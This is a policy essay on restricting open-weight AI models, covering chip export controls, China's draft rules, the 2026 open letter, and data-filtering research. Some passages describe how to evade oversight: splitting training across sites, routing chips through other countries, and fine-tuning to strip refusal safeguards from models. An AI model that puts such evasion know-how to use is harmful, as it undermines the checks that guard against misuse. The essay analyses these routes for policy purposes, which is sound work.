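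The record is good evidence against export rules that sellers help to enforce, but weaker evidence against hardware control in general. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of chips, with a serial number for every chip and independent inspectors, but no government has tried one. Such a register would need China's cooperation to cover chips already in the country, and China has little reason to help enforce a policy directed against it.

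### What Chinese developers built under the controls

DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared after the United States had restricted chip sales. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in May 2026 CAISI judged another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the leaders. Critics see such models as proof that the controls failed.

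Export controls didn't prevent China from developing strong open-weight models. It is harder to tell whether they slowed China down, because nobody can observe what its developers would have built with all the chips they wanted. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in 2025, and China had about 15 per cent. Export controls may explain some of that gap, which may in turn explain some of China's eight-month lag.

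Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that in July, Michael Kratsios of the White House claimed that Moonshot had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers it accessed through Thailand. If he is right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is evidence that developers could get around the controls by using chips abroad. It is not evidence that they no longer need the best chips, because a company that could manage without them would have little reason to seek them abroad.

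The roughly 600 chips in the Taiwan case could have completed Kimi K2's pre-training in about five months. Experiments would take several times more computing than the final run, so one shipment wouldn't be enough for a whole research programme. But a company with a few such shipments could train a model like K2, and smuggling on that scale is much harder for chip controls to stop than the construction of a 29,000-chip data centre.

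### Splitting a training run between sites

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data and calculates its own gradients. The groups then average their gradients and use the result to update the weights. If a model has 100 billion weights and each gradient takes two bytes, one set of gradients fills 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit line takes nearly three minutes, while a training step may take seconds. Developers therefore put the chips in one building with very fast connections between them, which makes the building easy to notice.

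Developers can reduce the traffic between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before averaging the results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites exchange data a five-hundredth as often as they would if they did so after every step. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient, and the developer has to deal with sites that run at different speeds or drop out.

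Sastry and colleagues considered massively decentralised training infeasible in early 2024. Later that year, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the rule above, the training took 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. This shows that the method works for a small model, but not that it would work for a model that needs 1,000 times as much compute.

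A developer could make a training cluster less visible by spreading its chips across several sites. If it divided 29,000 chips equally between ten data centres, each would draw under four megawatts before cooling and look much like any other commercial building. The developer would still have to obtain all the chips, so a register of chips would be a more reliable way to detect the cluster than satellite photographs.

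### From training to inference

Most AI computing is used to run models rather than train them. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of 60 per cent at Google and 80 to 90 per cent at Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, all from before the chatbot boom. Since o1, developers have also made models more capable by letting them write many more tokens before they answer, so training compute is a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

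Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, compared with six in training. The AI Security Institute allows 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. For Kimi K3, that comes to 2 operations × 100 million tokens × 104 billion weights, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly half a million times fewer than its pre-training probably took. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in 14 hours, though the model needs many more chips to fit in memory. No threshold on training compute would reveal such an attack, and a compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

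The shift to inference also makes training easier to spread across multiple sites. Much of the time in post-training goes to running the model on tasks, which the sites can do without exchanging gradients at every step.

But the same shift gives chip controls a second use. A country with few chips can run a downloaded model, but it can't run millions of copies at once. Chip controls could restrict a large automated cyber campaign even after the weights were public, though they wouldn't stop a single skilled criminal from using the model.

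### Acting before publication

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". The stages before publication are such chokepoints. A government can restrict chips before a training run, require a report during it, and test or secure the weights before anyone releases them. Each step involves few organisations and leaves time to change course.

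Washington can influence chip sales almost everywhere, but Moonshot's training runs and releases are under Beijing's authority, not Washington's. In October, Beijing proposed export controls that made users of Chinese open models worry about losing access to them. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but wants to make clear that it could.

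Critics of hardware controls argue that they only buy time. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls impose real costs and delays, particularly on the manufacture of advanced chips, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI now that developers around the world build on each other's published models. Lawfare likewise calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Denying China technology also gives it a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, though it was pursuing that goal long before 2022.

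The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* recommends more attention to the points where people use AI, such as cloud services and identity systems. That is sensible for hosted models, but someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines can avoid most checks at those points.

These critics are mainly concerned with whether one country stays ahead, but a policy that fails to ensure this might still delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Supporters of hardware controls don't claim much more than that. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such controls may influence when an ability becomes widely available, not whether it does, and that society should use the extra time to prepare.

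The amount of time depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the slowest of the rates considered earlier, a run that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 3,200 in two years and 360 in four. The leading models will probably still need enormous clusters then, so governments could still watch whoever builds them. But to stop someone from reproducing today's models, they would have to find a 360-chip cluster among thousands of ordinary data centres.

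## General-purpose use and the cost of restriction

A restriction that works can still do more harm than it prevents. Keeping bomb designs secret frustrated some physicists and historians but did the public little harm, because a warhead drawing has one practical use and a power company can run a reactor without it. Model weights are useful to nearly everyone, since the same file can translate letters, write software and explain algebra. A government that withholds the file to stop hackers therefore also denies the public those uses.

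Those users can still use the model if the developer offers it over a network. Withholding the weights then deprives them only of what they could do with a downloaded model but not with a hosted one. If the developer offers no hosted access either, the public can't use the model at all.

### Weighing harm against benefit

Let H be the expected harm from publishing a model's weights and B the expected benefit, measured in the same units over the same period. A restriction prevents a share of the harm, r, and loses a share of the benefit, l. It is worthwhile if

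rH > lB

Suppose the harm H is 10, the benefit B is 100, and the restriction prevents half the harm, so r is 0.5. The restriction then prevents 5 units of harm and loses 100 × l units of benefit, where l is the fraction of the benefit lost. It does more good than harm only if l is less than 5 per cent. These figures are invented, and the table shows other values.

| Case | H | B | r | The restriction pays if it loses |
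|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | Any share, even all of the benefit |
| Weights | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | Less than 5% |
| Weights, if the expected harm is ten times greater | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | Less than 50% |
| Weights, if the restriction hardly affects criminals | 10 | 100 | 0.05 | Less than 0.5% |

The US Commerce Department made this kind of comparison in January 2025, when it exempted published weights from its new export control. Gomes quotes its judgement that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". That balance could change, because H can grow as models improve.

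H is an average, so it does not distinguish a rare disaster from a steady loss. A certain loss of 10 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 both give an H of 10. Most governments would pay more to avoid the possible disaster, since a country can absorb a steady loss from fraud but might not recover from an engineered pandemic. Nobody can estimate the probability of such an event well. If it is one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, H rises to 100 and the restriction is worth up to half the benefit.

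Adding up gains and losses also hides who gets them. A restriction that saves hospitals more than it costs small software firms has a net benefit, even if the firms get nothing in return. Companies that sell closed models may profit from the restriction because their customers lose an alternative.

Finally, r falls as other developers catch up. Suppose a restriction lasts two years and halves the harm while it works, but somebody else publishes an equivalent model after six months. Over the two years, r is then 0.125 rather than 0.5. If law-abiding people may use the new model, they also get their benefits back after six months, so r and l both fall to a quarter of what they were and the result of the test doesn't change. If the law forbids them to use it, r falls but l stays the same, and the restriction is worthwhile only if it loses less than 1.25 per cent of the benefit. A ban on using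 a published model is therefore much harder to justify than a delay in publishing one.

### Is nuclear policy the wrong model?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear policy is a poor guide to governing AI because AI has so many uses. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics is the bomb. AI isn't a weapon, and most of its uses are likely to be commercial or for military tasks such as planning. Models might help people make weapons of mass destruction, but having more physicists also helps, and governments don't regulate physics degrees as they regulate weapons.

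The article adds that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a better AI model improves it incrementally. If open models slightly behind the best ones are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling a few leading companies won't prevent the most important uses.

The comparison with physicists is the weakest part of this argument. A physicist takes many years to educate, can refuse to help and can work in only one place at a time, whereas anyone with the weights and enough chips can run many copies of a model. Doubts about AI-assisted biological weapons are still reasonable, because the models gave so little help to the 153 beginners in the laboratory trial. Similar doubts about hacking are harder to sustain now that GLM-5.3 has produced working browser exploits.

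Breadth also increases the harm, H. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, write that people can fine-tune the same weights for anything from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack. H therefore includes fraud and hacking as well as biology, and withholding the weights reduces all of them. Since breadth raises both H and the benefit, B, it can't determine whether to restrict a model. But it is a good reason to prefer a narrow restriction, because removing a single dangerous ability preserves most of the benefit.

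AI Frontiers prefers relying on bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is an odd choice for avoiding strict controls, because it doesn't let companies sell a new drug until they have shown that it is safe and effective. A similar rule for weights would amount to licensing their release.

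### What people gain from open weights

The evidence on the value of open weights is mostly examples and arguments, and it doesn't provide a figure for B or l. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that any company with servers can offer a published model, so competition among hosts should push the price towards the cost of the computing. Kimi K3's first day only weakly supports this, because most of the seven hosts Willison found charged the same as Moonshot. Open models may also force the sellers of closed ones to charge less, which would benefit people who never download a model.

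Research is probably the use for which hosted access is the worst substitute, since some safety tests involve altering the weights.

Running a model privately has value too. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could produce the conversations because they were on its servers. A law firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no such records with a provider, though a court could still order the firm to hand over its own.

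Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argues that customers of a closed model not only pay money but also reveal information about their business through their prompts and corrections. Microsoft sells software for running models locally, so he has an interest in making this argument. But users can keep this information private by running smaller models locally. The Atlantic Council reports that more than thirty new laptops can run models of roughly 120 billion weights without a network connection. A restriction that applied only to models as capable as GLM-5.3 would preserve much of this privacy benefit.

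Governments use open weights to avoid depending on foreign companies. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of such efforts, counts 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Of those 40, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 trained from scratch and 4 did both, so more than half rely on somebody else's published weights. These figures are good evidence of demand but not of benefit, since a government can build a model that few people use.

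### Open weights and the concentration of power

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, values open weights because only they let users truly own an AI. He thinks that if AI becomes central to the economy, ownership could determine whether people are like free farmers or "corporate serfs". If a few companies held the only copies of systems everyone needed, they could dictate terms to their customers, and a government could order them to cut people off, as Washington did with Fable 5.

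Published weights reduce that power only partly, because few organisations can train a leading model and people who rely on open weights depend on those organisations to keep publishing new ones. Alexander also accepts that open weights remove the gatekeeper who might have stopped a criminal.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the effects of open models are often ambiguous or difficult to quantify, so people tend to judge them by the issue they already care about most. The test above doesn't solve that problem, but it does require consistency. Someone who gives extra weight to a small chance of a catastrophic attack should also give extra weight to a small chance that a company or government gains lasting control over everyone else.

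### The letter of July 2026

Jensen Huang of Nvidia made his first post on X eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, while a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models was under discussion. He used the post to oppose a ban and share an open letter, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). By 2 August, 235 companies and organisations had signed the letter (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

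Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task. The signatories expect competition among model developers to spread to chips, cloud services and applications, and they want customers to be able to change suppliers without losing what they have built. They admit that a developer can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

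They ask the government to fund shared datasets and testing tools, give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a common technique and want narrow legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying.

The letter contains no estimates of these benefits. Its case for safety relies on the precedent of open-source software, which outsiders can inspect and improve. The analogy is only partly sound. Outsiders can test an open model and train improved versions, but they can't find and correct a faulty line as they can in source code.

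Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia benefits from having many small AI builders, because they all need chips. Meta's open models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of the kind of distillation the letter defends. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Their support is therefore slightly better evidence than Nvidia's, unless they signed mainly to stay on good terms with customers or officials.

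### Why Anthropic didn't sign

Anthropic's absence drew almost as much attention as the letter. David Sacks wrote that Anthropic wouldn't stop until it had "kneecapped" open source, and the investor Bill Gurley suggested that Anthropic didn't want competition from open weights, according to The Next Web.

Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. In the terms of the test, r would be close to zero while l would not.

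Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. This danger exists whether or not that government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that its developer gives only to an army. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

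He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase some kinds of competition and give customers more control, but he disagrees that access for everyone necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. This is speculative, but vaccines do take much longer to arrive than software fixes.

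Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to an open model that fails its safety tests. If nobody could publish it, his policy would amount to a ban on dangerous open models, but not on all open models. That is much narrower than the restriction his critics accused him of wanting, and it would not affect most of B if the tests identified the right models. The Hindustan Times objects that all three of his measures favour companies that already have plenty of computing power. Exempting small developers answers part of this objection, but a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic would still have to pay for the tests and might not be able to buy the chips.

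### Sovereignty and China's draft export rules

After the US government cut off access to Fable 5 in June, foreign governments had a new reason to want model weights on their own machines. But the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically replaces one dependency with another.

In September Lawfare compared Chinese open weights with the subsidised telephone equipment China once supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over it. On this view, free weights are a way to get customers to adopt the systems around them.

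The comparison is imperfect because those systems don't have to be Chinese. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips the day after its release. A country that has downloaded the model can also keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but it still depends on China for the next model, which it may not get.

That became a practical concern on 16 October, when China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that 23 of them involve AI. The draft would restrict the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, also reports a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations,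 the same number the Biden administration used. The public had until 15 November to comment, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering affected transfers immediately.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, interprets the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. However, the draft would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Foreigners could also keep using certain Chinese models over a network. But hosted access doesn't help a government that wants weights so that nobody can switch them off, and officials could later change the procedure for automatic licences.

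Chinese officials appear to be weighing the same costs as American ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described a system taking shape in August, in which developers would release basic models freely, the state would review the most advanced, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

Sorting models into tiers limits the loss of benefit, but someone has to decide where each tier begins. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that a misclassified open model will spread worldwide. For example, the threshold of two trillion weights covers Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3, which has about 700 billion weights and is much better at hacking than Kimi K3. Only the rule about rankings might cover GLM-5.3.

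### Can developers remove the dangerous part?

Officials who publish a report can hold back a secret annex. Nobody can reliably hold back part of a finished model in the same way, because information about a subject such as viruses isn't stored in a separate part of the file. Developers can train a model to refuse questions or try to remove a subject from it, but somebody with the weights can usually undo either change within a few hundred steps of further training.

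The alternative is never to teach the model the subject, by removing documents about it before training begins. This is called data filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deep Ignorance* on biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, using all the documents for some models and a filtered set for others.

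The filter had two stages. A program first looked for terms on a list drawn from 24,453 biology papers, and let through any document that contained fewer than two of them. That cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents. A small language model then classified the rest as safe to keep or to be removed. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document that contained two or more of the listed terms.

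The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about topics such as altering viruses, chosen to indicate dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models still resisted relearning the knowledge after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't restore it either, though it quickly undid the effect of one method applied after training.

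The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. That price wouldn't deter anyone, but getting the data might, because the collection of questions and papers that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost its makers more than $200,000, and a real attacker would need more sensitive material.

Filtering has a serious gap, because a model can use information supplied in its prompt even if it never learned it in training. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, made them fail again. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

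O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone able to find the passage could read it without a model. That is true of a simple fact but less true of a difficult paper, which a model might explain or apply to a failed experiment. Leaving out this knowledge can even be useful for hosted models, because a company could filter its model for everyone and then give the missing papers to approved scientists.

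A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained, as John Aristotle Phillips worked out a bomb design from ordinary physics. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, which were not competitive even with others of their size. The filter also removed useful knowledge. In the last phase of training, the word list alone flagged 9.4 per cent of documents, and the filter's second stage let nearly half of those back in. One of the test questions asks which modified viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which a doctor developing gene therapy would want to know.

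Filtering is also unlikely to work as well for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking depends partly on programming skill, so a developer who removed enough text to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model for programmers. Amodei mentions newer research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as another promising way to make open models safer.

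### Encryption, the closest precedent in breadth

Encryption is the earlier restricted technology closest to AI in how many people need it. As businesses came to rely on encryption, the same restrictions did more harm, while doing little to stop determined users, who got it anyway. A government that restricts weights would have to reassess the harms and benefits every year or so.

It is easier to restrict some uses of a model while preserving others than to do the same with encryption, because a model does many jobs and encryption does one basic job for many people. A developer who filters virology out of a model takes little from an accountant who uses it. Weakening a cipher exposes a bank's messages as much as a criminal's. Models are closer to encryption when it comes to hacking, because a defender looking for a flaw needs the same skill as an attacker.

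Restricting weights may also do less harm than restricting encryption did, even though AI has more uses, because many users can make do with hosted access. But R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Encryption controls mostly determined who could use encryption easily. A restriction on weights could have the same effect once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, because criminals will ignore a ban on using that model, while hospitals will comply.
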